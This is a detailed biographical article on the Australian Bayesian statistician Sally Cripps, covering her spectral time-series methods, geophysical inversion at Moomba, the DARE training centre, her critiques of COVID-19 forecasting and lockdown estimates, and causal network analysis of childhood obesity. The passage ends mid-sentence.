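# Sally Cripps: Bayesian statistician and co-director of the UTS Human Technology Institute

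## Training in statistics and the business school years

Sally Cripps is an Australian statistician who specialises in Bayesian inference, which states beliefs as probabilities and updates them when data arrive. According to *Sally Cripps*, her author page at the Australian public policy magazine The Policymaker, she is Professor of Mathematics and Statistics at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS) and co-director of its Human Technology Institute, which works on the development, use and regulation of technology such as AI. UTS (2022) announced her appointment to the institute in November 2022.

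Cripps's first degree was in chemical engineering at the University of Sydney, and she also has a doctorate in statistics from the University of New South Wales (UNSW) and an MBA from the University of Western Australia, according to *Sally Cripps*, a biography in the Coursalytics course directory from her time at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. When Donnellan (2021) asked her in *Spotlight on women in tech* why she had chosen a career in technology, Cripps said she had been "hopeless at everything at school except maths".

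She published her earlier papers as Sally Wood. According to *Sally Wood*, a 2014 biography from MPavilion, a Melbourne architecture and events programme, she began her academic career in the mathematics schools of Northwestern University in Chicago and UNSW. She then moved to business schools: the Australian Graduate School of Management at UNSW, Melbourne Business School, and the Business Analytics discipline at the University of Sydney, where she was a professor by 2014. Firm dates for these posts are scarce, but *AdaptSPEC*, a December 2012 article by Rosen, Wood and Stoffer, lists her as an associate professor in Melbourne, so she probably moved to Sydney between then and 2014.

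We can safely infer that Wood and Cripps are the same person. The 2014 biography of Wood and the later one of Cripps list the same chemical engineering degree and the same MBA, from the same two universities, and both include the spectral analysis of time series as a research interest. The software also supports this inference. *BayesSpec* (2017), by Rosen, Wood and Stoffer, is a package for the statistical language R with a maintainer at the University of Sydney. Bertolacci, Rosen and colleagues (2019) extended the 2012 method in *AdaptSPEC-X* and added the new code to that package. Their author list includes Sally Cripps of the University of Sydney but not Wood.

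### Bayes' rule and why it needs sampling

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, the probability a person gives to a hypothesis before seeing the data. The likelihood is the probability of the data if the hypothesis holds. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the updated probability. For a hypothesis $H$ and data $D$:

$$P(H \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(D \mid H)\,P(H) + P(D \mid \text{not } H)\,P(\text{not } H)}$$

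Suppose a hydrologist puts the chance that a district has shifted to a drier climate at 0.30, and a dry year follows. Such a year has probability 0.8 if the climate has shifted and 0.2 if it has not. The posterior probability of a shift is therefore (0.8 × 0.30) / (0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.70) = 0.24 / 0.38, or about 0.63. This is roughly double the hydrologist's initial estimate, but it doesn't settle the question. If the next year is also dry, and one dry year does not in itself make another more likely, the hydrologist uses 0.63 as the new prior and the posterior rises to about 0.87.

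With two hypotheses, the bottom of the fraction is a sum of two terms. A realistic model has many unknown quantities, each free to take any value in a range, and the sum has to cover every combination. Ten unknowns on a coarse grid of 100 values each make 10²⁰ combinations. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) is a family of algorithms that draw samples from a posterior that nobody can compute directly. In its simplest form, the algorithm holds one set of values, proposes a small random change, and calculates the ratio of the new set's posterior probability to the old set's. The sum is the same for both, so it cancels. The algorithm always accepts a move to a more probable set, and accepts a move to a less probable one with a probability equal to the ratio. If it runs for long enough, it spends time in each region in proportion to that region's posterior probability, so a statistician can estimate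 almost anything about the posterior by counting and averaging the samples. Poorly chosen proposals can make the necessary run impractically long. Cripps's Coursalytics biography lists designing better proposals among her specialities.

### Curves that adapt to the data

Wood's papers of the 2000s dealt with nonparametric regression, which fits a curve to data without fixing the curve's formula beforehand. A common tool is the smoothing spline, a flexible curve with one setting that controls how much it may bend. A single setting works badly when the true curve is flat in one stretch and wiggly in another. In *Bayesian mixture of splines for spatially adaptive nonparametric regression* (2002), Wood, Wenxin Jiang and Martin Tanner blended several splines, each with its own setting for its own region, and let the weight on each spline vary from place to place. In *Model selection in spline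 nonparametric regression* (2002), Wood, Kohn and colleagues chose among candidate models by approximating each model's posterior probability with the Bayesian information criterion, a formula that weighs a model's fit against its number of parameters. *Locally Adaptive Nonparametric Binary Regression* (2007) extended the blending approach to yes-or-no outcomes.

AdaptSPEC applies the same concern to time series. It estimates the spectrum, which breaks the variation in a series down by frequency. For example, the spectrum of monthly rainfall in a place with strong seasons has a spike at one cycle per year. The textbook estimate assumes that the series is stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour stays constant. Brain recordings and climate records often violate that assumption, and the analyst then has to decide where one regime ends and the next begins. A 2009 method by Rosen, Wood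 and Stoffer divided the series into small sections at fixed positions. AdaptSPEC instead treats the number of segments and the positions of the cuts as unknowns, with priors and posteriors.

Within a segment of $n$ observations $x$, the method uses an approximate likelihood due to the statistician Peter Whittle:

$$p(x \mid f) \approx (2\pi)^{-n/2} \prod_{k=0}^{n-1} \exp\left\{-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log f(\nu_k) + \frac{I(\nu_k)}{f(\nu_k)}\right]\right\}$$

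Here $f$ is the unknown spectrum, the $\nu_k$ are evenly spaced frequencies, and $I$ is the periodogram, a raw measure of how strongly the data match a wave of each frequency. Each term is largest when $f$ equals $I$. Maximising the likelihood alone would therefore produce a spectrum that copies every accidental spike in the periodogram, so the smoothness has to come from the prior. Rosen and colleagues wrote the logarithm of the spectrum as a constant plus ten cosine curves, and gave the sizes of those curves a common variance. A small variance keeps the spectrum nearly flat, and a large one allows it to vary more. The algorithm samples the variance along with everything else instead of fixing it at a single best value.

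The prior on the cuts gives equal probability to every number of segments from one up to a chosen maximum. Each cut is equally likely to fall anywhere after the previous one that leaves room for every segment to have at least a minimum length, which is 40 observations in the paper's illustrations.

Ordinary MCMC cannot search this space, because a model with four segments has more unknowns than a model with three. Rosen and colleagues used reversible jump MCMC, a variant that can add or drop unknowns as it runs. In each iteration, the algorithm tries moving one cut and redrawing the spectra on either side of it. It also tries changing the number of segments by one, either by splitting a segment or by merging two neighbouring ones. The algorithm runs for thousands of iterations, and each one yields a way to divide the series, with its own set of spectra.

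The estimate at each time is an average over all of those divisions, so a method built from separate blocks can follow gradual change. Rosen and colleagues showed this with two artificial series of 500 observations, in which a coefficient governs how each value depends on the one before. In one series the coefficient jumped from −0.5 to 0.5 halfway through, and the probability that the change had already happened rose in a single step. In the other, the coefficient moved gradually between the same values over the whole length. The sampled cuts spread out along that series and the probability climbed slowly, so the averaged spectrum changed slowly too.

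AdaptSPEC also estimated the number of segments well. On an artificial series of 1,000 points with breaks after points 300 and 600, it assigned a posterior probability of 99.75% to there being three segments and placed the breaks, on average, at 300.5 and 597.9. On 50 series with no break, the median probability of a single segment was 99%. These tests were easy, since most of the simulated breaks were large, but they show that the method does not add false segments when the model allows more.

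### Has El Niño changed?

Rosen and colleagues then examined an ongoing climate dispute about the El Niño Southern Oscillation, a recurring disruption of ocean and atmosphere in the tropical Pacific that affects weather around the world. At the time, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) stated on its website that El Niños had become more frequent and intense in recent decades. Such a change should alter the spectrum.

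They ran AdaptSPEC on three indicators: the difference in air pressure between Tahiti and Darwin from 1876 to 2011, a sea surface temperature index from 1950 to 2011, and air pressure at Darwin alone from 1951 to 2010. With a maximum of four segments, the prior probability of a single segment, and so of a constant spectrum, was 0.25. The posterior probabilities were 0.95, 0.93 and 0.99 respectively.

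An earlier study by Trenberth and Hoar had reached the opposite conclusion by testing for a change from 1981 onward. Rosen and colleagues objected that testing a single date amounts to a prior belief that any change certainly happened then. Choosing the most suspicious year after looking at a series that drifts up and down also leads researchers to find breaks too often. AdaptSPEC avoids this by spreading its prior over all permissible dates. Rosen and colleagues ended their paper by suggesting that NOAA update its website.

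The objection to the 1981 test is strong, but the claim that a change in frequency or intensity is "very unlikely" calls for a little more caution. Each additional segment adds unknowns with very wide priors, and Bayes' rule penalises a model for spreading its probability so widely. The analysis could therefore favour the simpler model even if El Niño had changed modestly. The three indicators also measure much the same phenomenon over overlapping years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent results would be.

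The paper's other application used recordings from inside the skull of one epileptic patient, in five-minute stretches of 60,000 observations each. In the minutes before a seizure, the most probable number of segments was six on both channels. In recordings from at least four hours before a seizure, it was three on one channel and nine on the other. Rosen and colleagues found abrupt surges of low-frequency power before the seizure, where an older method had estimated a gradual build-up. Data from one patient cannot establish a warning sign, but the example shows that smoothing can hide sudden changes.

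### From one series to many

AdaptSPEC analyses one series at a time, and that series must be complete. Climate and health agencies tend to hold hundreds of series with gaps. AdaptSPEC-X, which Cripps worked on with support from an Australian Research Council Future Fellowship, analyses such series jointly. It first circulated in 2019 and, according to the MaRDI portal's *Sally Cripps*, was published in a journal in June 2022.

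The new model contains several AdaptSPEC components, each with its own cuts and spectra. It also adds average levels to each component. Every series comes from one of these components, with probabilities that depend on fixed characteristics of the series, such as latitude and longitude. Nearby places therefore tend to share components and pool their evidence, and the model can estimate a spectrum for a place with no measurements. The algorithm draws new plausible values for the gaps at every iteration, so the results reflect the uncertainty about them.

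Bertolacci and colleagues applied AdaptSPEC-X to monthly rainfall at 151 Australian sites from September 1914 to June 2004, a total of 162,778 observations. At two example sites in the south-east, the posterior probabilities that average rainfall was lower in January 2004 than in January 1950 were 0.94 and 0.97, in line with a 2007 climate report from several Australian government agencies. In the tropical north, however, the report showed rainfall rising by around 40 millimetres a decade in the region of one site where AdaptSPEC-X gave a 0.91 probability of a decline. Bertolacci and colleagues note this conflict but don't explain it. Part of the reason may be that the model's probability compares two dates, while the report gives a trend across fifty years. Pooling could also contribute. In their simulations, the model did worst on a group of 8 series out of 100, whose estimated averages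 it pulled towards those of the larger group around them. The median error there was 0.09, against less than 0.02 elsewhere.

Bertolacci and colleagues' second application covered weekly measles incidence in the 48 contiguous US states and the District of Columbia from 1928 to 2003, with 26% of the values missing. The estimates fell steeply after the vaccine was introduced in 1963, levelled off around 1970 and fell again around 1980, roughly in step with government funding for elimination. The yearly cycle also disappeared. Some researchers had declared a resurgence of measles, so the team checked for a rise between 1995 and 2003. The highest probability of a rise in any state's average incidence was 0.68, in Oklahoma, which they considered no evidence of a rise. The probabilities of a rise in variability ranged from 0.81 to 0.87, which they considered weak evidence.

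## Data science centres at the University of Sydney

At the University of Sydney, Cripps went from developing statistical methods to running research centres that applied them. The first was the Centre for Translational Data Science (CTDS), which the university launched on 27 October 2016 to work on practical problems in areas such as crime, youth unemployment and medicine. According to IoT Hub's *Sydney Uni launches new data science research centre*, its director, Hugh Durrant-Whyte, wanted researchers to start with a problem and look for a data science solution. In Engineers Australia's *Using data translation to solve real world problems* (2016), he contrasted this with inventing an algorithm and then searching for a use for it.

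The University of Sydney's 2016 launch announcement, *Data Science Centre to drive research innovation and discovery*, does not mention Cripps. However, according to *Our members*, a page of biographies from ATN, a network of Australian universities, she cofounded and co-directed CTDS. The university was calling her co-director by October 2018 and director by August 2019.

The centre's first list of projects included both current work and plans, so it is better evidence of the centre's ambitions than of its results. The university paid for five data scientists to work with doctors at Westmead in western Sydney. In one project, they aimed to predict from routine pathology tests whether a patient would return to hospital within a month. With the New South Wales (NSW) Police Force, CTDS and the university's Institute of Criminology were building models of domestic violence in central Sydney.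 An aged care project was to test over 100 indicators of quality, such as nutrition and injuries, with data from more than 400 homes. CTDS also joined an effort to map the geology under the weathered rock and sediment that cover about 80% of Australia.

In October 2018, Cripps signed an agreement with Mark Girolami of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The two institutes had already begun collaborating on air quality, crime and natural resources, according to the University of Sydney's *Data science research collaboration MOU signed* (2018). Cripps said at the time that many decisions about natural resources rested on limited data and rudimentary analysis, with little appreciation of uncertainty. Her next centre made this argument its stated purpose, in nearly the same words.

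Cripps also held a visiting fellowship at the Turing Institute and a Future Fellowship from the Australian Research Council (ARC). Her profile at The Conversation lists both without dates, but she probably held the Future Fellowship around 2019, since it supported her work on AdaptSPEC-X. According to her biography on Coursalytics, a course directory, she also chaired a section of the International Society for Bayesian Analysis. The biography gives no dates for this role and is weaker evidence than a statement from the society would be.

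### Searching for granite at Moomba

Drilling is expensive, so geologists often rely on instruments at the surface, which measure the combined effect of everything beneath them. Quite different arrangements of rock can produce the same readings. Inversion means working back from the readings to the rocks that could have caused them. In *Efficiency and robustness in Monte Carlo sampling of 3-D geophysical inversions*, Scalzo, Kohn and colleagues (2018) investigated how much the result of an inversion depends on the analyst's choices. Cripps conceived the study, secured funding for it with Girolami and co-supervised the design of its methods.

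The study covered a block of ground 35 kilometres long, 35 kilometres wide and 12 kilometres deep at the Moomba gas field in South Australia. An earlier project had searched it for granite hotter than 270 °C, a possible source of geothermal energy. Scalzo and colleagues represented the block as six layers, with the granite in the fifth. They used 101 numbers to describe the boundaries between the layers and the rock properties of each layer.

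The prior for those numbers drew on seismic surveys, which indicate how deep the layers lie, and on 115 rock samples from earlier drill holes. A program called Obsidian calculates the gravity, magnetic and electrical readings that any given version of the block would produce at the surface. The likelihood is high when these are close to the real readings. MCMC then collects many plausible versions of the block, and the share of them with granite at a given point is the probability of finding granite there.

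This posterior has several separate peaks, each of them a different kind of underground that fits the data. An algorithm that moves in small steps can get stuck on one peak. Obsidian therefore runs several chains of samples side by side, each with a different target:

$$P_\beta(\theta \mid D) \propto P(D \mid \theta)^{\beta}\,P(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the list of unknowns and $D$ is the data. When $\beta$ is 1, the target is the true posterior. As $\beta$ falls towards 0, the data count for less and the peaks flatten, so a chain can move between them more easily. Neighbouring chains sometimes swap positions, which lets the chain at $\beta = 1$ reach peaks that other chains have found.

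Scalzo and colleagues compared three ways of proposing the next step within a chain. The simplest takes random steps of the same typical size in every direction. An adaptive version shapes its steps to fit the samples it has already collected. The preconditioned Crank–Nicolson method (pCN) blends the current position with a fresh draw $u$ from the prior:

$$\theta' = \sqrt{1-\eta^2}\;\theta + \eta u$$

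In this formula, $\theta$ is measured from the centre of the prior, and $\eta$, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the step. The squares of the two weights add up to one, so if $\theta$ has the spread of the prior, $\theta'$ does too. The proposals are therefore consistent with what geologists already believe about the block, and the algorithm accepts or rejects a step based only on how well the new position fits the data.

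All three methods sample from the same posterior and would give the same results if they ran for long enough. In practice they gave visibly different estimates of the density of the rock in the third layer, which had two plausible ranges. The simple method moved between the two ranges, but the weight it gave to each changed from run to run. None of the adaptive method's four chains reached the higher range. Only pCN stabilised, after about 70,000 samples, and covered both ranges.

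Successive samples in a chain resemble each other, so it takes many of them to equal one independent draw from the posterior. The longer runs by Scalzo and colleagues show how much the methods differed in cost:

| Method | Samples per independent draw (slowest unknown) | Processor hours per independent draw | Average uncertainty about granite (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random steps | 42,800 | 8.1 | 0.68 |
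| Adaptive steps | 310,600 | 53.8 | 0.61 |
| pCN | 24,300 | 6.2 | 0.62 |

In the last column, 0 bits means certainty about whether granite is present and 1 bit means even odds. A probability of 17% or 83% gives about 0.66 bits. The adaptive method was by far the slowest, yet it gave slightly less uncertainty than the others. Low uncertainty is therefore no evidence that a sampler has converged.

For example, with invented numbers, suppose a hole costs $10 million and returns $30 million if it hits hot granite. Drilling then pays on average if the probability of granite is above one in three. Suppose also that the light and dense versions of the third layer are equally probable, and that the chance of granite under the site is 50% in the light version and 10% in the dense one. The correct probability is 30%, so the company should not drill. A sampler that never finds the dense version gives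 an estimate of 50%, which makes drilling appear profitable. Comparing several chains of the same sampler may not expose the error, because they can all miss the same peak.

The damage was more limited at Moomba. The three methods produced roughly similar maps of granite at a depth of 3.5 kilometres, although their results for the third layer differed. Other choices changed the maps more. When the team assumed less about the size of the errors in each instrument's readings, a bridge of granite appeared between the main body and the eastern edge of the block. They could still pick out the granite without the rock sample data, but when they removed the seismic data on the depths of the layers, the average uncertainty rose to 0.90 bits and they learned nothing reliable about where the granite was. A company without seismic data might gain more from a seismic survey than from better software.

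The team also smoothed the gravity and magnetic readings onto a regular grid, as is often done in publicly released surveys. This turned roughly 100 readings per instrument into 552 data points without adding any information. With this larger dataset, the sampler failed to converge and gave a more confident but misleading answer, in which the granite bridge was gone. Scalzo and colleagues left this test out of the 2019 journal version.

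If the remaining uncertainty is large, the next step is to find the drill hole that would reduce it most. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimisation and Joint Inversion for Active Sensor Fusion* (2020) describes a way of choosing holes one at a time, with a new inversion after each. Its test also used Moomba, with the average of the earlier project's posterior serving as the "true" underground. The selection algorithm had no access to this model except through simulated holes, each of which revealed a little of it. Such a test can show whether the method recovers a known model, but not that it finds real granite, because the stand-in truth was itself an uncertain estimate.

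### DARE

The projects planned for Cripps's second centre, the ARC Training Centre in Data Analytics for Resources and Environments (DARE), also included choosing drill holes in sequence. In August 2019, the Australian government announced almost $4 million for the centre, which the University of Sydney expected to cost $11 million in total. The Australian Research Council's *ARC Training Centre in Data Analytics for Resources and Environments (DARE)* (2021) lists the grant as A$3,973,202, for a term from 26 August 2020 to 25 August 2025. A University of Western Australia staff profile of a DARE deputy director puts the centre at about $8 million. The $11 million and $8 million totals may count the partners' contributions differently.

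DARE's main academic partners were the University of New South Wales and the University of Western Australia. AMSJ's *New research centre to focus on data science in sector*, a mining trade report, also lists the gold miner Newcrest, the insurer IAG, the consultancy McKinsey, Geoscience Australia, Water NSW, several other public bodies, the Turing Institute and the University of Leeds. IAG, McKinsey and the mining company Rio Tinto, which is not on the list, had discussed such a partnership with CTDS in 2018.

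In its proposal, the DARE centre argued for studying minerals, water and biodiversity together, because a decision that helps in one area can do harm in another. A mine may bring in money but lower the groundwater that farms and wildlife depend on. Most existing methods for weighing competing goals treat outcomes as certain. DARE proposed to assign probabilities to outcomes and revise them as information arrived, so that a company or regulator could also work out what to measure next.

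When DARE formally launched in May 2021, Cripps said that superficial uses of "Big Data" methods could create a false sense of security. The smoothing test at Moomba illustrates her point. She also said that a gigalitre of water earns about fifty times as much in mining as in agriculture, but that the country needs both. The University of Sydney described DARE as Australia's first cohort-based PhD program in data science, meaning that students would start and train together.

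Under the proposal, the centre would have 15 PhD students over its life. They would begin with a three-week boot camp in probability, statistics and programming. Over the next four months they would take three compulsory courses and complete a group project with data from DARE's partners. Each student would then choose a research topic that combined data science with a field such as hydrology or geology. Students would divide their time equally between their university and the company or agency hosting the project, and those making satisfactory progress could spend six months at the Turing Institute.

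By the time DARE was recruiting, the placement had become a fixed one-year term. The University of Sydney's *Become a DARE PhD*, a flyer for students starting in August 2020, advertised scholarships of up to $40,000 a year and listed 19 projects. One, with Newcrest and Geoscience Australia, was to find the best order in which to drill exploratory holes. Another, with Water NSW, was to look for the causes of bacterial growth in water catchments. A third, with the Western Australian Biodiversity Science Institute, was about how to sample troglobites, animals that live only underground.

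There is much less evidence of what DARE delivered, though it did take on PhD students and contribute to outside projects. In a water management project reported in August 2022, its researchers did the probabilistic modelling and showed how to deal with uncertainty in water measurements, according to *Research unlocks the power of data in water management* by NSSN, a research network funded by the NSW government.

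DARE held its final symposium on 4 February 2025, about six months before the grant ended. Cripps had by then left for CSIRO and later UTS, and the organisers billed her as keynote speaker and DARE's "founder and inaugural Director". In the event notice, DARE claimed to have "trained a new generation of data scientists", but did not say how many had graduated or where any of them had gone to work. The programme featured projects by PhD candidates, so some students had evidently not finished.

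According to the proposal, DARE would also benefit industry by substantially reducing the cost of mineral exploration and developing techniques for finding ore bodies that would otherwise stay hidden. A single additional ore body would, by the proposal's estimate, be worth billions of dollars. The symposium notice mentions no discovery or measured saving. That does not show that the research failed, since exploration can take many years and mining companies have reasons to keep their results private. A count of completed PhDs would be much easier to publish, and would show whether DARE met its target of 15 students.

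## Pandemic forecasts, causes of child obesity and the move to CSIRO, 2020 to 2022

In early 2020, while setting up DARE, Cripps began checking other people's forecasts of the COVID-19 pandemic. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington was forecasting daily deaths in each US state, and its model was mentioned at a White House press conference on 31 March. Each forecast had a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the actual number 95% of the time. Cripps and her colleagues tested these intervals in *Learning as We Go* (Marchant, Samia et al., 2020).

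If the intervals had been accurate, about 5% of states, or two or three out of 50, would have fallen outside them on a typical day. From 30 March to 2 April, between 51% and 76% did. The paper's discussion section gives the range as 49% to 73%, and its first version gave up to 70% for next-day forecasts. By any of these figures, the intervals were far too narrow. IHME widened them in April, which reduced the misses, but they increased again after an update in early May.

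Cripps sent the results to the statistician Andrew Gelman, who published her letter on his blog. In *Hey! Let's check the calibration of some coronavirus forecasts* (2020), Gelman welcomed the test but said he would be surprised if people took the IHME model as more than a baseline, since it just fitted a curve to deaths. Some readers objected that states reported deaths in bursts, so a smooth forecast could be roughly right and still miss two days in a row. The model had predicted too few deaths in some states on 31 March and too many in the same states a day later. A reader in Montana added that the state had only four deaths by 30 March, so a miss there hardly mattered in practice. These are fair points about the central forecasts, but they don't justify the intervals, because an interval for reported deaths has to allow for uneven reporting.

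### Four models of New York

Cripps then worked on a broader test with the Stanford epidemiologist John Ioannidis and two of her long-standing co-authors, Ori Rosen and Martin Tanner. Chin, Samia and colleagues (2020), in *A Case Study in Model Failure*, compared four models' forecasts of daily deaths in New York state up to 5 June. Only 10.2% of the predictions came within 10% of the death counts that the modellers themselves had used. The intervals also missed too often:

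| Model | First forecast | Deaths outside the 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| IHME | 25 March | 45.7% at first, 26.0% after an April revision, 47.4% after a May revision |
| Youyang Gu | 2 April | 31.1% overall |
| University of Texas at Austin | 14 April | 14.6% one day ahead, 67.5% fourteen days ahead |
| Los Alamos National Laboratory | 16 April | 40.0% one day ahead, 9.1% fourteen days ahead |

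IHME's forecasts improved in April, but its intervals had widened to roughly 300 to 2,000 deaths a day. Wider intervals catch more of the outcomes but can become too wide to be useful. Los Alamos had the best intervals for forecasts of five days or more, but it started forecasting after New York had made its major decisions.

Unreliable data was part of the problem. The team compared five sources of data on daily deaths in New York and found that they disagreed substantially. After corrections for earlier errors, one showed a negative number of deaths on 19 April.

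IHME also forecast intensive care bed use. Its forecasts from the last week of March were much too high for 1 April, even though their intervals were 5,000 to 15,000 beds wide. In late April it predicted that New York would need no intensive care beds by mid-May, which was much too low. Chin and colleagues argued that expectations of overwhelmed hospitals did harm, because hospitals discharged over 4,500 COVID-19 patients to nursing homes under a directive of 25 March. IHME published its first forecast the same day, so that forecast can hardly have prompted the directive, though other forecasts may have.

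They recommended testing models in real time, with measures of accuracy chosen in advance, as in a clinical trial. A model that had failed and been revised would have to predict new data accurately before regaining influence.

IHME's director, Christopher Murray, answered critics in public, but he was responding to an article on the health news site STAT, not to Cripps's team. In Fox News' *Dr. Murray addresses concerns over COVID-19 models being used to guide policy*, he said the critics favoured models that predicted far more deaths. He added that all models are flawed and that IHME would happily compare its predictions with others' over the next week or two.

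### Had forecasting failed?

Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020) made a much more general case in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*. One model had predicted over 23,000 deaths within a month of the state of Georgia reopening, but 896 people died. The researchers blamed forecasting failures on poor data, wrong assumptions, groupthink and a narrow focus on COVID-19 deaths, among other causes. They conceded that it is far easier to criticise a model than to build one. They praised modellers who published their predictions and data, and criticised the Australian government for keeping its predictions secret.

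In June, Ashish Jha of Harvard said that the United States would pass 200,000 deaths sometime in September. Ioannidis and colleagues listed this forecast alongside the failures and noted that daily deaths had dropped by early July, before rising again. The country passed 200,000 deaths in September, as Jha had forecast.

Gelman (2020), in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, objected to an earlier draft. He argued that the flaws in IHME's model were not typical of more serious models, and he defended Imperial College London's models, while disclosing that he had worked with one of their authors. He also pointed out that Ioannidis had himself estimated in April that US deaths that season would stay below 40,000. By 26 June the toll was almost 125,000. The version published in August acknowledged that Ioannidis's own forecasts had failed.

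Later evidence suggests that the problem went well beyond IHME. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases from 24 teams. When cases were growing in the three largest waves, the 95% intervals contained the actual number less than half the time. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* found that around two-thirds of the models did no better than assuming that case numbers would stay the same. Both studies concern cases, not deaths, but they support Cripps's complaint that modellers were overconfident.

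In a University of Sydney article (2020) on the failings of British and American COVID-19 models, Cripps nevertheless called lockdown "the sensible thing to do" at the outbreak of the pandemic. She wanted governments to use models that also covered lockdown's other effects, such as domestic violence and deaths from cancer and heart attacks.

### What lockdowns achieved

Imperial College researchers had estimated in the journal *Nature* that lockdowns cut transmission by about 80% in 11 European countries. Their model let the reproduction number, which is how many people each infected person goes on to infect, change only when a government introduced a measure. If people had already begun to stay at home voluntarily, the model still attributed the benefit to some measure. For US states, the researchers used a different model, in which the reproduction number followed data on people's movements.

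Chin, Ioannidis and colleagues (2021), in *Effect Estimates of COVID-19 Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions*, applied both models to Europe. Under the first model, lockdown was again the most effective measure in the original 11 countries. Under the second, it had little or no benefit, because the reproduction number was typically very low before lockdown began. In the United Kingdom, for example, the number had already fallen from about 4.5 to 1.5. Both models reproduced the daily deaths reasonably well, but the second did better on standard Bayesian measures.

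The Imperial researchers, who refereed the paper, replied with a third model that included both movement and lockdown, and found that lockdown still reduced transmission. When Cripps and her co-authors added the other measures to that model, they found a benefit from banning public events but no consistent effect from lockdown.

The claim that the estimates depend on the model is well supported. The evidence that lockdowns did little is weaker, since a lockdown works mainly by reducing movement. A model that includes only movement may predict deaths better and still not show why people stayed at home. The timing of infections does count against a large effect, but it is imprecise because researchers had to infer it largely from deaths weeks later. Cripps and her co-authors said they were not claiming that lockdown had no impact.

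Soltesz, Gustafsson and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of interventions on COVID-19*, also argued that the Imperial data did not justify conclusions about individual measures. Cripps later co-authored *Uncertainty and inconsistency of COVID-19 non-pharmaceutical intervention effects* (Müller, Padberg and colleagues, 2026), which reanalysed Germany's official evaluation with nine statistical methods and found much wider intervals. Only a few measures, such as restrictions in public spaces, were clearly associated with transmission, and even those were hard to separate from measures that began at about the same time, such as physical distancing.

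### Which lever to pull

By November 2021, Cripps had moved to CSIRO's Data61 as research director of its Analytics and Decision Sciences program. She told Donnellan that she liked its focus on practical problems and its access to AI research across the country. She also wanted data science to move beyond prediction. She said that many models with different factors can give exactly the same prediction, but a decision maker wants to know "which levers to pull".

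A directed acyclic graph (DAG), a diagram of variables joined by arrows without loops, makes the difficulty precise. Let $S$ be a family's socio-economic status, $P$ a parent's body mass index (BMI, a measure of weight relative to height) and $C$ the child's BMI. Two possible DAGs are:

$$S \rightarrow P \rightarrow C \qquad\text{and}\qquad S \leftarrow P \rightarrow C$$

In both DAGs, status and the child's BMI are correlated, but status adds nothing to a prediction of the child's BMI once the parent's BMI is known. If the relationships are linear with normally distributed errors, the two DAGs fit any dataset equally well. However, raising a family's status changes the child's BMI in the first DAG and has no effect on it in the second. More data of the same kind cannot determine which DAG is correct, but an experiment or outside knowledge could.

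The number of possible DAGs is a separate obstacle. Three variables make three pairs, and each pair can have no arrow or an arrow in either direction. Two of the 27 combinations are loops, which leaves 25 DAGs. With twenty variables there are about 10⁷². Cripps told Donnellan that because "data alone is not enough", researchers have to narrow the choice by working with people who know the problem.

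### The causes of child obesity

Her example was a project on childhood obesity for the Paul Ramsay Foundation, an Australian charity. Zhu, Marchant and colleagues later published the results in *Bayesian network modelling to identify on-ramps to childhood obesity* (2023), with Cripps as the last author. They used a national survey that followed 5,107 children from infancy and 4,983 from the age of 4 or 5, with visits every two years between 2004 and 2016. They analysed 12 datasets, each covering one of these groups at one visit and including about 25 variables, such as income, diet, sleep and screen time.

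For a DAG $G$ with unknown strengths $\theta_G$ on its arrows, the posterior probability is:

$$P(G \mid D) \propto P(G)\int P(D \mid \theta_G, G)\,P(\theta_G \mid G)\,d\theta_G$$

The integral averages the fit over all possible strengths, so a DAG scores well only if it explains the data without finely tuned strengths. Expert knowledge enters through the prior $P(G)$. Zhu and colleagues drew up a blacklist of arrows that the experts considered illogical or infeasible. For instance, an arrow from a child's BMI at age eight to the same child's birth weight would run backwards in time. They then sampled plausible DAGs for each dataset, using a form of MCMC that searches groups of DAGs instead of one DAG at a time.

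In every dataset, at least 99.6% of the sampled DAGs had a path from socio-economic status or a parent's schooling, through a parent's BMI, to the child's BMI. (The abstract gives "over 99.99%", which doesn't match the detailed results.) Up to age 6, the child's BMI was directly connected only to the parents' BMI and to birth weight. At ages 8 to 9, 99.1% of the sampled DAGs also had an arrow to the child's BMI from how active the child chose to be in free time. The main influence on that choice was electronic games for boys and sleep for girls.

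Zhu and colleagues concluded that low socio-economic status and low parental schooling are the main root cause of childhood obesity, and that helping more people finish high school may reduce it. Cripps told Donnellan that the finding led the foundation to redo its strategy on social disadvantage and to fund further research at Data61.

The evidence for this intervention is weaker than the percentages suggest. At ages 8 to 9, a rise of one standard deviation in socio-economic status lowered the child's BMI by only 0.062 standard deviations. Cripps said that education was the only thing the team had found to drive parents' status, but the arrow ran from the main carer's schooling to status in just 48.6% of the sampled DAGs, and from the second parent's schooling in 44.4%. The survey also calculates status partly from parents' education, which by itself creates some connection between the two.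 The analysis does not establish that finishing school raises a person's later income, although this is plausible.

A probability of 99% also holds only under the model's assumptions. Zhu and colleagues warned that the results may not apply to poorer countries and that unmeasured factors could have produced misleading arrows. Genes are an obvious candidate, since parents and children share them. Each DAG uses data from a single visit, so the arrow from activity to BMI could partly reflect heavier children choosing to be less active.

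A later study, *A longitudinal causal graph analysis investigating modifiable risk factors and obesity*, used the order of events to reduce that problem. Researchers followed 5,112 European children over three rounds of data from 2007 to 2014 and found only indirect possible paths from early activity and media use to obesity six years later. Zhu and colleagues looked for effects at a single age, so the two results can both be right, but the European result gives less reason to expect lasting benefits from changing a child's activity alone.

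### Four kinds of uncertainty

At Data61, Cripps also wrote an essay with Hugh Durrant-Whyte, her former colleague at CTDS, who was by then in the Office of the NSW Chief Scientist and Engineer. Cripps and Durrant-Whyte (2022), in *Uncertainty*, distinguished four kinds of uncertainty in environmental decisions. Inherent uncertainty would remain even with perfect knowledge, as with the roll of a fair die. Parameter uncertainty concerns the unknown numbers within a model, such as the density of a rock layer at Moomba. Model uncertainty is about which model is right. Bayesian inference handles all three in a single formula for the probability of an event $E$:

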